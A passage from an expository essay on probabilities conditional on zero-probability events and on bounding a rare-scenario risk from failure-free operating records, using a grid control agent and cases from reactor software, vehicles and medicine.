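Critics reply that people often learn an event without learning a partition. Easwaran cites the statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who object that a statistician told only that two quantities are equal must still be able to work out a distribution. Myrvold adds that a circle is the same however anyone describes it, so the description should not change a probability conditional on the circle.

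### Popper functions and Rényi spaces

The main alternative is to drop the partition and take P(A given B) as the basic quantity. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi both wrote down rules for it in the 1950s. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives a version with three axioms:

1. P(B given B) = 1.
2. If A₁ and A₂ cannot both occur, P(A₁ or A₂ given B) = P(A₁ given B) + P(A₂ given B).
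3. If A can occur only when B does, and B only when C does, P(A given C) = P(A given B) × P(B given C).

If C is certain, the third axiom reduces to the ratio formula when P(B) is positive. When P(B) is zero, it becomes 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which holds for any value of P(A given B).

The analyst also has to choose which events can serve as conditions. Rényi did not require the set of all possibilities to be one of them. Suppose an industry database lists eight occasions on which a control centre lost both links, two of which ended in harm, and no one knows how many runs the industry made in total. The database gives P(harm given both links lost) = 1/4, but P(both links lost) has no value, which Rényi's rules allow. But in his later books he ruled out conditions that have probability zero within a larger condition, so his later theory covers conditions with no assigned probability but not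 those with probability zero.

Popper's rules allow conditions that have probability zero. In the version that Halpern calls a Popper space, if an event is a permitted condition, then so is any event that contains it, and so is any part of it that has positive probability given the whole event. Popper himself applied his rules to sentences, including contradictory ones, and given a contradiction every sentence has probability 1. "If both links fail while one of them works, the agent is safe" would therefore have probability 1, and so would the same sentence with "causes harm" in place of "is safe". An assessor who uses Popper's rules has to distinguish a scenario that has probability zero from one whose description is contradictory.

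The mathematician John Kemeny showed that if there are only finitely many basic statements, every Popper function consists of layers of ordinary probabilities. To find a conditional probability, the assessor goes to the first layer in which the condition has positive probability and applies the ratio formula there. With invented numbers, the grid planners' layers might look like this:

| Outcome of a run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
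|---|---|---|---|
| A link works, safe | 0.999999 | 0 | 0 |
| A link works, harm | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| Both links fail, phone works, safe | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Both links fail, phone works, harm | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both links and phone fail, safe | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Both links and phone fail, harm | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Ordinary probabilities come from layer 1, so the probability that both links fail is 0. If both do fail, the probability of harm is 0.01, from layer 2. If the phone line to the operator has also failed, the probability of harm is 0.3, from layer 3. The possibility that the phone line fails does not raise the 0.01, because that failure has probability 0 even when both links fail.

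### Called-off bets

De Finetti reached similar rules through betting. In his approach, a ticket pays 1 if S occurs and the agent is safe, and nothing if S occurs and harm follows. If S does not occur, the seller calls off the bet and refunds the price. An assessor's P(safe given S) is the price at which the assessor would either buy or sell this ticket. Setting this price doesn't require dividing by P(S), so it is defined even if P(S) is zero.

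A set of such prices is coherent if no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose. With conditional bets, it is less clear what counts as "certain to lose". Suppose an assessor prices "safe given S" at 0.99 and "harm given S" at 0.05, and a bookmaker sells the assessor both tickets for 1.04. If S occurs, exactly one ticket pays 1, and the assessor loses 0.04. If S does not occur, the assessor gets the money back, so the loss is not yet certain.

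If the assessor's P(S) is 0.001, the bookmaker can make the loss certain by also selling the assessor a bet that costs 0.00002 and pays 0.02 if S occurs. The assessor then loses about 0.02 if S occurs and 0.00002 if it doesn't. But if P(S) is zero, this bet costs nothing, so the assessor still breaks even if S doesn't occur. Prices that add up to more than 1 would therefore pass the test just because the scenario has probability zero.

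Peter Williams closed this gap in the 1970s, in a theory that also covers ranges of probabilities, and Eugenio Regazzini did so in the 1980s. Under their stricter test, the assessor is incoherent if some combination of bets loses in every case where at least one of them is not called off. The prices of 0.99 and 0.05 fail this test because bets at those prices can be combined to lose whenever S occurs.

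Coletti and Scozzafava (1998), in *Null Events and Stochastical Independence*, give a procedure for applying the test. In their example, someone tosses a coin, and tosses it again if it comes to rest leaning against a wall. The assessor gives heads and tails on the first toss a probability of 1/2 each, so leaning has probability zero. The assessor also holds that, if the coin leans, the second toss is equally likely to give heads or tails. These judgements would be inconsistent if every condition had to have positive probability. Coletti and Scozzafava instead solve one set of equations for the whole experiment, then a second set for only the outcomes that received zero in the first. The second set gives 1/2 to each result of the second toss. The judgements are coherent if every set of equations in the sequence has a solution, and the solutions are layers like those in the table.

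An assessor can check a few conditional claims for coherence without inventing probabilities for their conditions. Mečíř (2019), in *Foundations for conditional probability*, gives a general coherence requirement that applies whether P(S) is positive, zero or undefined. He proves that a set of claims meets this requirement exactly when it can be extended to a full system of conditional expectations derived from a single ranking of uncertain quantities.

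### Lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities

Economists use layers directly and call them lexicographic probabilities, because they use them to compare options the way a dictionary orders words. They compare expected values in layer 1 first, and use layer 2 only to break ties. In Halpern's example, layer 1 gives two states a probability of 1/2 each, and layer 2 gives the first state a probability of 1. Someone with these probabilities would rather win $1 in the first state than $1 in the second, but would rather win $1.01 in the second state than $1 in the first. A function P(A given B) that satisfies the three axioms cannot represent this preference, so lexicographic probabilities can carry more information than Popper functions.

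If the utility placed S in layer 2, it would rank the agent with the lower h higher only when two agents were exactly tied in ordinary runs. Even the slightest advantage in ordinary runs would outweigh the difference in S between an agent that always stops and one that always causes harm. That would be a poor rule for a storm that can really bring down both links.

The remaining approach keeps the ratio formula but allows probabilities to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If the probability that both links fail is an infinitesimal ε, and the probability that they fail and harm follows is 0.01 × ε, the ratio is 0.01. To combine the layers in the table into a single function, the planners can multiply layer 2 by ε and layer 3 by ε², add the layers together, and rescale the total to 1. The probability of harm given that both links fail then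 differs from 0.01 only by an infinitesimal.

Hájek objects that no one can say which number ε is. The usual proof that infinitesimals exist relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without providing a way to construct them, and the proof yields many different number systems with no basis for choosing one. Hájek also points out that countable additivity, the standard rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events, does not make sense for infinitesimals. He allows that some other construction might escape his objection. Halpern mentions a much smaller number system, made by adding a single infinitesimal to the real numbers. This system is large enough for the grid example, and the planners do not need to know which infinitesimal ε is because it cancels out of the ratio.

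### When the accounts agree

Halpern compares Popper spaces, lexicographic probabilities and infinitesimals. He counts two representations of uncertainty as equivalent if they rank all uncertain payoffs in the same order by expected value. By this standard, lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent when there are finitely many possible outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, infinitesimals are strictly more general than lexicographic probabilities, and also more general than Popper spaces.

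Popper spaces match a subclass of lexicographic probabilities, in which each layer gives probability zero to the outcomes reserved for later layers. With infinitely many outcomes, the match depends on countable additivity. It can fail without it, as in an example that Halpern credits to Stalnaker and Easwaran retells, which has infinitely many numbered scenarios. Given any finite group of them, the scenarios in the group are equally likely, but given the whole list, each has probability zero. No sequence of layers can represent this, because any two scenarios are equally likely given that pair, so all of them would need the same positive probability in the same layer, and infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to more than 1. Halpern also finds that the match can fail if the analyst allows conditioning only on some events, such as the information a player could receive in a game, and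 not on the larger events that contain them.

A hazard analysis has a finite list of outcomes, so Popper functions, layers and infinitesimals all give the same h, up to an infinitesimal, and an analyst can use whichever is most convenient. The choice between these and Kolmogorov's partitions matters more, because with partitions the vehicles' h depends on which partition is used.

### The check across scenarios

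The axioms still rule out some combinations of claims about scenarios with probability zero. Suppose S₁ is the loss of both links in a storm and S₂ is their loss through a faulty software update, and the two never happen together. If one team reports that the agent is safe with probability 0.999 given S₁, another reports 0.999 given S₂, and a third reports 0.9 given "S₁ or S₂", the three reports are inconsistent.

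By the second axiom, the probability of safety given "S₁ or S₂" is the sum of two parts, one for safety in S₁ and one for safety in S₂. The third axiom turns each part into a product. If w is the probability of S₁ given that S₁ or S₂ occurs, the result is

P(safe given S₁ or S₂) = w × P(safe given S₁) + (1 − w) × P(safe given S₂)

This is a weighted average of 0.999 and 0.999, so it must be 0.999 for any w. A bookmaker could exploit the reports by selling the utility tickets for "safe given S₁" and "safe given S₂" at 0.999 each, and buying from it a ticket for "safe given S₁ or S₂" at 0.9. If either scenario occurs, the payments for safety cancel out and the utility loses 0.099. If neither occurs, everyone gets their money back.

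If the third team was also thinking of causes that the other two had not considered, it has to add a third scenario for "any other cause". If the agent would be safe in only half of those cases, an overall figure of 0.9 means that other causes account for about 20% of double link failures. Readers can also use the averaging formula to find unstated judgements. An assessor who reports 0.999 given S₁, 0.9 given S₂ and 0.95 given either must consider S₁ and S₂ about equally likely, even if the model gives both probability zero.

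The check can fail for infinite lists. Suppose someone picks a whole number, with every number equally likely, which is possible only without countable additivity. The probability that the number is even seems to be 1/2. But the numbers can also be sorted into groups of three, each with one odd and two even numbers: 0, 1 and 2, then 3, 4 and 6, then 5, 8 and 10, and so on. Given any of these groups, the probability of an even number is 2/3. The overall probability therefore lies outside the range of the conditional ones, which mathematicians call a failure of conglomerability. Easwaran regards this as a serious drawback of theories without partitions. A safety team with such probabilities could plan a test knowing that every possible result would raise its confidence in its claim.

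### What coherence leaves open

A single claim about one scenario of probability zero is almost unconstrained. Coletti and Scozzafava prove that if B has probability 1, and A is neither certain nor impossible when B fails, the probability of A given not-B can take any value from 0 to 1. In the grid table, the planners could replace the 0.99 and 0.01 in layer 2 with 0.1 and 0.9 without changing layer 1. A developer who puts h at 0.01 and a critic who puts it at 0.9 can therefore both be coherent and agree on every probability for ordinary runs.

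A tiny positive P(S) helps only slightly. With q at 10⁻⁶, a limit of 10⁻⁵ on total risk still allowed every value of h. To narrow h down, an assessor needs a further judgement that relates S to better-known situations. For example, if losing only the main link leads to harm in 2% of cases, and the assessor is confident that losing both links is at least as dangerous, h must be at least 0.02. Evidence about losing the main link then constrains h through coherence, but the judgement that connects the two scenarios has to come from engineering.

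The mathematician Lester Dubins proved that anyone with coherent probabilities can extend them to every possible condition. But his proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no standard way to calculate the values. Easwaran therefore doubts that such complete systems can describe anyone's beliefs. Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities, by contrast, can often be calculated from a density.

### Are such probabilities worth having?

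Myrvold concludes that probabilities conditional on events of probability zero are mostly "more trouble than they are worth". He thinks the obvious answers in Hájek's examples come from symmetries that people assume without noticing. Suppose a dart hits a random point between 0 and 1. Given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, Hájek says the probability of 1/4 is surely 1/2. But the same throw can be described by the square root of the dart's position, which makes the two points 0.5 and about 0.87. Square roots near 0.87 are about 1.7 times as common as those near 0.5, which suggests a probability of 0.37 for the first point. A rule that all points in a finite set are equally likely would avoid the conflict, but it would also make a value far out in the tail of a sharply peaked distribution as likely as one at the peak.

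In other cases, two attractive symmetries contradict each other. The philosopher Cian Dorr imagines a fair coin that someone tosses every day, with no first or last toss. Tosses are independent, so even if every past toss was heads, the probability of heads today should be 1/2. It should also make no difference which day counts as today. Compare "heads on every past day" with "heads today and on every future day". One day later, the same phrases cover "heads on every day up to and including today" and "heads on every day from tomorrow". The first now includes one more toss and the second one fewer, so the first should be less likely relative to the second than it was before. But if it makes no difference which day counts as today, their relative likelihood must stay the same. That is possible only if heads today is certain given heads on every past day. Dorr accepts this and gives up independence,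 while Myrvold would rather leave the conditional probability undefined.

Myrvold accepts probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero when the set-up supplies the partition. In an example from Thomas Bayes, a ball comes to rest at a distance x from the left side of a table of width 1, and a second ball then lands to the left of it with probability x. Each exact x has probability zero, but no one would divide up the possibilities in any way except by x. An engineer's curve of the probability of failure at each wind speed is similar. Myrvold notes that even in Bayes's example the same information could be stated for ranges of x. He argues against Easwaran that no instrument has infinitely many possible readings, so a real experiment needs only a finite partition.

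In the vehicle case, the engineer loses nothing by following Myrvold's advice, replacing "the same speed" with "within 1 km/h" and using the ratio formula. In the grid case, the zero was only a simplification, and the planners can replace it with a small positive estimate. They will still have to judge separately what the agent would do, because knowing q does not give them h. The sabotage case best supports Hájek. If the utility has no defensible probability of an attack, inventing one would add an unfounded number to the safety case and no information about the agent. The utility can instead state h directly, describe the attack precisely, and check the claim against its claims about other causes of a lost feed.

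## What a record without failures shows

The most readily available evidence for a low h is usually a clean operating record. Suppose the grid agent has completed ten million runs, about 27 years of work at a thousand runs a day, and has never caused harm. This is good evidence that the total risk per run is low, but the record includes only about ten storms that cut the feed.

### The rule of three

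Suppose the scenario has occurred n times without harm, and that each time the chance of harm was h, whatever happened the other times. The probability of such a record is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls as h rises. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this probability reaches 5%:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten clean instances, the upper bound on h is 0.26. If h were any higher, ten clean instances in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

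When h is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − h is close to −h. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can exclude a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%. The approximation works well for n above 30. At n = 10 it gives 0.30 instead of 0.26, and at n = 1 or 2 it gives more than 1. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

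The 95% means that, whatever the true h is, at least 95% of bounds calculated this way will lie above it. It doesn't mean that h has a 95% probability of being below 0.26 in this particular case. An assessor can only state such a probability by starting from a probability distribution for h. A flat distribution would give a bound of 0.24 after ten clean instances, but other distributions can give very different bounds.

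### Runs and instances

Applied to all ten million runs, the rule of three bounds the total risk at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or 3 in 10 million. The same limit applies to the scenario's term in the total:

q × h ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁷

If no one has counted the feed losses or estimated q separately, the clean runs only put an upper limit on the product of q, the chance that the feed fails during a run, and h, the chance that the agent causes harm when it does. The record fits a q of 10⁻⁶ with an h of 0.3 just as well as a q of 3 × 10⁻⁷ with an h of 1, which would mean that the agent causes harm every time the feed fails.

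The utility can bound h directly by counting the feed losses, without using the runs in which the feed held. If q is 10⁻⁶, the utility should expect ten losses, but there could easily be five or sixteen by chance. Five would allow an h as high as 0.45, and sixteen would allow one as high as 0.17.

| Clean instances in the record | Highest h not excluded (95%) | Resulting risk per run if q rises to 1% |
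|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.0026 |
| 299 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A record without failures rules out no values of h if the scenario never occurred, and almost none if it occurred once. Supporting the utility's original claim that h is at most 0.01 requires 299 clean instances. With one instance per million runs and a thousand runs a day, collecting them would take more than 800 years.

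The last column matters when the utility puts the agent to a new use. If it moves the agent to a remote network where storms cut the feed in 1% of runs, the risk per run could be as high as 0.0026, nearly 9,000 times the bound from the old record. At a thousand runs a day, that would mean two or three harmful runs daily. The true risk may be far lower, but the ten million clean runs don't rule out one this high, because they may have been clean mostly because the scenario was rare.

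### Using a bound in later calculations

If the utility has only a bound on q as well, multiplying the two bounds gives an overly pessimistic bound on the risk. Suppose 1,000 runs on another network contained no feed loss, so that q there is at most about 0.003. Multiplying this by the bound of 0.26 for h gives 0.00078. For the true risk to be that high, q and h would both have to be unusually high. If the assessor starts from flat distributions for q and h, the probability that the risk exceeds 0.00078 is less than 1%, not 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounding can make comparisons between options incoherent, because some figures are much more pessimistic than others.

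Using a conservative upper bound on a false-alarm rate can lead to a less cautious decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes what happened when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.00023, and with that figure the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The upper bound made false alarms look more common and so made the disorder look less likely. An operator could make the same mistake with a feed-failure alarm that has never sounded falsely, by using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate to decide how seriously to take its first alert.

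### The 4,602 demands

An evaluator who can create the scenario does not have to wait for it to occur. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a plan to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A demand is a situation that requires a shutdown, and the target was a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand. This is a conditional risk, with the demand as the scenario. The target could be fairly modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software.

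The utility owned a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and it planned to run 5,000 of them without a failure. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.01 gives 4,603 as the number needed for 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts from a flat distribution needs 4,602. A stricter target needs proportionally more demands. A target of 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000 without a failure, according to a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 reproduced in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*.

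Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen after a failure. One proposal was to repair the fault and repeat the test, but software whose failure probability is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each time. Even if the repairs achieved nothing, it would have about a 50% chance of passing within 69 attempts. They therefore include earlier failures in the calculation, which raises the total to 6,635 demands after one failure. If the software fails on its 1,000th demand, it must complete another 5,635 without failure after the repair, which is more than the original test required. Their rule does not account for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

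They also warn against treating software that has passed as if its failure probability were known to be 1 in 1,000. In the remaining 1% of cases the probability could be anything above that. They prefer to calculate the probability that the system will survive a stated number of future demands. Starting from a flat distribution, the probability of m further clean demands after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

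After 4,602 clean demands, the next 100 will all be clean with a probability of 0.98.

### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

If m equals n, the formula gives almost exactly one half, so a system that has worked without failure for some period, and about which nothing else is known, has an even chance of doing so for the same period again. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this result to argue that testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability. Aircraft makers may need flight-control software to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. To have even a 50% chance of 10⁹ further hours without failure, they would need a record of 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take 114 years to accumulate that many hours.

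An assessor who starts out confident that the software is good can reach such a target with less testing, but the claim then depends mostly on that initial confidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) say in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the evidence for this confidence would have to be improbably strong.

The limit applies mainly to total risk. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, a yearly probability below 10⁻⁷, would take 30 million clean years to show at 95% confidence. The bound needed on h is usually much less strict, so splitting a risk into q and h can reduce the testing needed. To show directly that the grid agent's risk from feed losses is below 10⁻⁸ per run, the utility would need 300 million clean runs. If it knows that q is at most 10⁻⁶, it needs 299 clean feed losses. It can estimate q from the history of its cables, including years before it had an agent.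 The hard part is then obtaining 299 feed losses that resemble real ones.

Another response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number only about 1,000. Regulators could not have had test evidence for the whole life of the type, but they needed confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months passed without failures, they could support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. The process starts from an argument, made before any flights, that the software is probably free of faults.

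This works poorly for rare scenarios. In six months the grid agent would complete about 180,000 runs, and there is a more than 80% chance that none of them would include a feed loss. In that case, the utility would be extending its confidence about a scenario the agent had still not encountered.

### What the count assumes

All these calculations assume that the test cases match the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each case must have the same probability of being generated in testing as of occurring in real operation. For a claim about h, this requirement applies to the mix of cases within the scenario.

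Suppose the screen went blank in nine of the grid agent's ten clean feed losses and kept showing old readings in the other. If future losses have the same 90:10 mix, the bound on h is 0.26. If new equipment makes the two kinds equally common, the same ten instances give a bound of 0.49. This is the highest average of the two kinds' risks that would still give such a record a 5% chance. The bound nearly doubles because half of future losses will be of a kind the agent has met only once.

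The count also assumes that the instances are independent. Littlewood and Wright think this is reasonable for a reactor, where demands are far apart and the system restarts in between. It is less reasonable if a single storm cut the grid's feed ten times in one night, with the same lines down and the same crews at work. The utility would then have closer to one instance than ten, and its bound would be closer to 0.95 than to 0.26. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to check how well an assessor's confidence holds up when independence is in doubt.

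Someone must also recognise harm when it happens. If the utility notices only half of all harmful runs, ten apparently clean instances are compatible with an h as high as 0.52. Safety monitors that can intervene make the record harder still to interpret (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). If a monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

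Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the utility retrains the agent after eight feed losses, the new version's record includes only the two that came later, unless there is a reason to count the earlier eight as well.

### Borrowing from similar scenarios

An assessor with so few instances will naturally look for similar ones to add. Suppose the utility also has 300 clean feed losses from planned maintenance in calm weather. Pooling these with the ten storm losses gives 310 clean instances and a bound just under 0.01, so the utility could report that it had met its target.

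The pooled calculation is correct for storms only if a feed loss is equally dangerous in both kinds of weather. If h were zero in calm weather and 0.2 in storms, the utility would still have an 11% chance of seeing this record. The pooled figure is a sound bound on the average risk when 97% of feed losses happen in calm weather, but the utility asked about the risk in storms.

Every feed loss belongs to many classes, such as losses in storms, losses in severe storms, losses at night and losses at any utility with similar equipment. Each class can give a different estimate of h, and the data do not determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrow class resembles the case of interest more closely but contains fewer instances. Salako and Muhammad count a vehicle's decisions within a set of conditions they call an operational slice. In their example, a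 vehicle running version 5.2 of the software drives through a city junction with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Decisions at the same junction at a speed just above that range belong to a different slice.

Hierarchical models are one compromise between pooling everything and pooling nothing. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) discusses these models, which treat the risks of similar pieces of equipment as related but not identical. Such a model estimates how much the risks vary and moves the estimate for a group with little data towards the average. A record with no failures is a poor basis for this, because every group has the same observed failure rate of zero. The data cannot show how much the true risks differ, so the assessor has to supply most of that information.

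An example from medicine shows how much the borrowed evidence can lower a bound. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of 0.15% for the old agent. An assessor who expects the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and is 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, gets a bound of 0.11% from the same patients. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the belief that the two agents are alike. Chemistry may support that belief, but 167 patients are too few to test it.

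### From an old environment to a new one

IEC 61508 allows a "proven in use" argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a good record usually stays relevant after a small change. They assume only that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one.

Stress tests can justify such a premise. If testers make the difficult types of demand more common than they are in use, but keep each type otherwise the same, the system should fail at least as often in the test as in use. Suppose engineers think feed losses are more difficult to handle when they leave old readings on the screen. A record from a network where half of all feed losses do this would be cautious evidence for a network where only a tenth do. The argument fails if the engineers are wrong about which type is more difficult.

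In the main example from Salako and colleagues, a company has tested an automated vehicle in City A and wants to deploy it in City B. It wants 95% confidence that the vehicle causes a fatality at most once in 10⁸ miles, roughly the rate of human drivers in the US. For each city, it is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than that. With evidence from City B alone, it would need 75.5 million miles there without a fatality. Salako and colleagues then add the miles from City A and a 95% confidence that City B is no more dangerous than City A. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest final confidence consistent with these beliefs.

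As clean miles accumulate in City A, the number of clean miles needed in City B falls at first and can reach zero. But after roughly 500 million miles in City A, further clean miles there begin to reduce confidence in City B, and the number needed in City B eventually grows without limit.

The reason is the 5% doubt about City B. The company has not said what it would expect if City B were more dangerous, so the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle is almost perfect in City A and just misses the target in City B. Every clean mile in City A makes it more likely that the vehicle is almost perfect there, which also makes the worst case more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief absurd. They advise looking for evidence that rules it out, since nothing the company has stated does. For example, engineers could show that the vehicle does not depend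 on detailed maps that exist only for City A.

### A pooled estimate that hid a weakness

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show what pooling can hide in real data. They trained an image-recognition model on a public collection of driving scenes, measured how many of the people in 10,000 further images it detected, and sorted the results by weather and time of day.

| Condition | People detected | People missed | Share detected |
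|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The pooled figure of 65% is very precise and describes clear days well. In fog at dawn or dusk, the model missed three people in four, but those conditions account for only 22 observations, less than 0.1% of the total. Even if the model had missed all 22, the pooled figure would have fallen only from 65.32% to 65.30%.

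Twenty-two observations are enough to reveal a serious weakness. A standard 95% interval for the share of people detected in fog runs from 8% to 45%, well below the pooled figure. The same number of observations could not have shown that the model was safe, because even 22 detections out of 22 would have been consistent with a miss rate of 13%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the interval assumes independent observations and several people can appear in the same foggy image.

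The CUBICS method keeps a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each situation and combines them into an overall figure, weighting each by how often the situation arises. The weights can then be adjusted for each use. On a foggy harbour road where half of all encounters with people were in fog at dawn or dusk, the model would detect people in about 44% of all encounters, if the estimates from clear days and from fog carried over.

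Separate estimates for each situation depend on correct labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, even a small share of mislabelled data visibly raised the estimate for fog. Many situations would also have little or no data, since ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. In their test set, a truck in fog at night appeared once, and the model missed it. Their method estimates a 33% detection rate for that situation, mostly because of its neutral starting assumption, and they mark it as needing targeted tests. The overall figure also gives no weight to situations that no one has encountered or thought of.

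## Stating a range instead of a single probability

The CUBICS estimate of 33% for trucks in night-time fog came mostly from a neutral starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, an equally neutral assumption, would have given 25%. A reader who sees only the estimate cannot tell how much it depends on the choice of assumption. An assessor can show this by stating a range of probabilities, which is wide when there is little evidence and usually narrows as evidence comes in.

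### Lower and upper probabilities

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gives a standard account of such ranges. In it, an assessor may name separate prices for buying and selling a ticket, whereas de Finetti required one price for both. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the grid agent causes harm in a feed loss, and is refunded if the feed holds. An engineer might buy it for up to 0.002, sell it for 0.03 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between. The highest buying price, 0.002, is then the lower probability of harm, and the lowest selling price, 0.03, is the upper probability.

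The same opinion can take the form of a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all fit what the assessor is willing to assert. The lower probability of harm is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to harm, and the upper probability is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion.

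A set of probability distributions can contain more information than the ranges taken from it. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probabilities of drawing blue and yellow can each be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set. Similarly, an engineer may be unsure how dangerous feed losses are in calm weather or in storms, but sure that they are at least as dangerous in storms. A safety case that reports only two overlapping ranges leaves out that judgement.

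### One record, several answers

Many common starting assumptions about h are beta distributions, which have two settings. One is the mean t, the probability of harm that the assessor expects before seeing any data. The other is the strength s, which is how many instances the starting opinion counts for. After n instances, of which a ended in harm, the probability of harm in the next one is

(a + s × t) / (n + s)

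The uniform prior, the flat distribution used earlier, has t = 1/2 and s = 2. The Jeffreys prior has t = 1/2 and s = 1. Walley's imprecise beta model fixes s but allows every t between 0 and 1, which gives a range:

lower probability = a / (n + s), upper probability = (a + s) / (n + s)

For a record without harm, the answers are as follows.

| Clean instances | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Walley's model, s = 1 | Walley's model, s = 2 |
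|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 |
| 299 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0 to 0.0033 | 0 to 0.0066 |

With no instances, both single priors put the probability of harm at 0.5, which looks like a finding about the agent. Walley's range of 0 to 1 is vacuous, meaning that it asserts nothing, which accurately reflects the lack of evidence. The single priors would also give 0.5 after 200 feed losses, 100 of which ended in harm, even though the utility would then know a great deal about the agent. Bernard (2006) makes this objection to single priors in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. With the same 200 feed losses, Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 0.495 to 0.505.

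Single priors can also depend on how the analyst sorts the outcomes. Suppose one analyst records feed losses as "safe" or "harm", and another as "safe", "injury" or "customers cut off". After ten clean losses, a uniform prior gives the first analyst a probability of harm of 0.083 and the second 0.154, because two of the second analyst's three outcomes are harmful. Walley's model for several outcomes, the imprecise Dirichlet model, gives both analysts 0 to 0.167. Walley illustrated the problem with a bag of marbles. Someone who doesn't know what colours are in the bag can't list the possible outcomes, so the probability of drawing red shouldn't depend on how they list the other colours. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that also makes no assumption about the number of categories.

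The figures in the table are probabilities of harm in the next feed loss, so they are lower than the 95% bounds in the previous section. A safety claim also needs the assessor's probability that the stated bound is wrong. After ten clean instances, the probability that h exceeds 0.01 is 0.90 with the uniform prior and 0.65 with the Jeffreys prior. Walley's model with s = 1 gives a range from 0 to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The upper end comes from the same calculation that gave the requirement of 299 clean instances, and after 299 it falls just below 5%.

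Bernard uses a similar example to show that reasonable priors can disagree even when there is plenty of data, contrary to common belief. After 100 trials without a failure, the probability that the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 1,000 still ranges from 0 to 0.905, depending on the prior. The range is wide because 100 trials without a failure would be likely whether the true chance was just below that threshold or just above it.

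### The choice of s

In Walley's model, s works like a number of unseen instances. The lower probability of harm is calculated as if all of them were safe, and the upper probability as if all of them were harmful. s is also the number of real instances needed to halve the width of the range from 1 to 0.5. If s is close to zero, a single feed loss without harm brings the upper probability close to zero. If s is very large, the range hardly narrows.

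The choice of s matters because the evidence needed grows with s. To lower the upper probability of harm in the next feed loss to 0.01, the utility needs 99 feed losses without harm if s is 1, 198 if s is 2, and 990 if s is 10.

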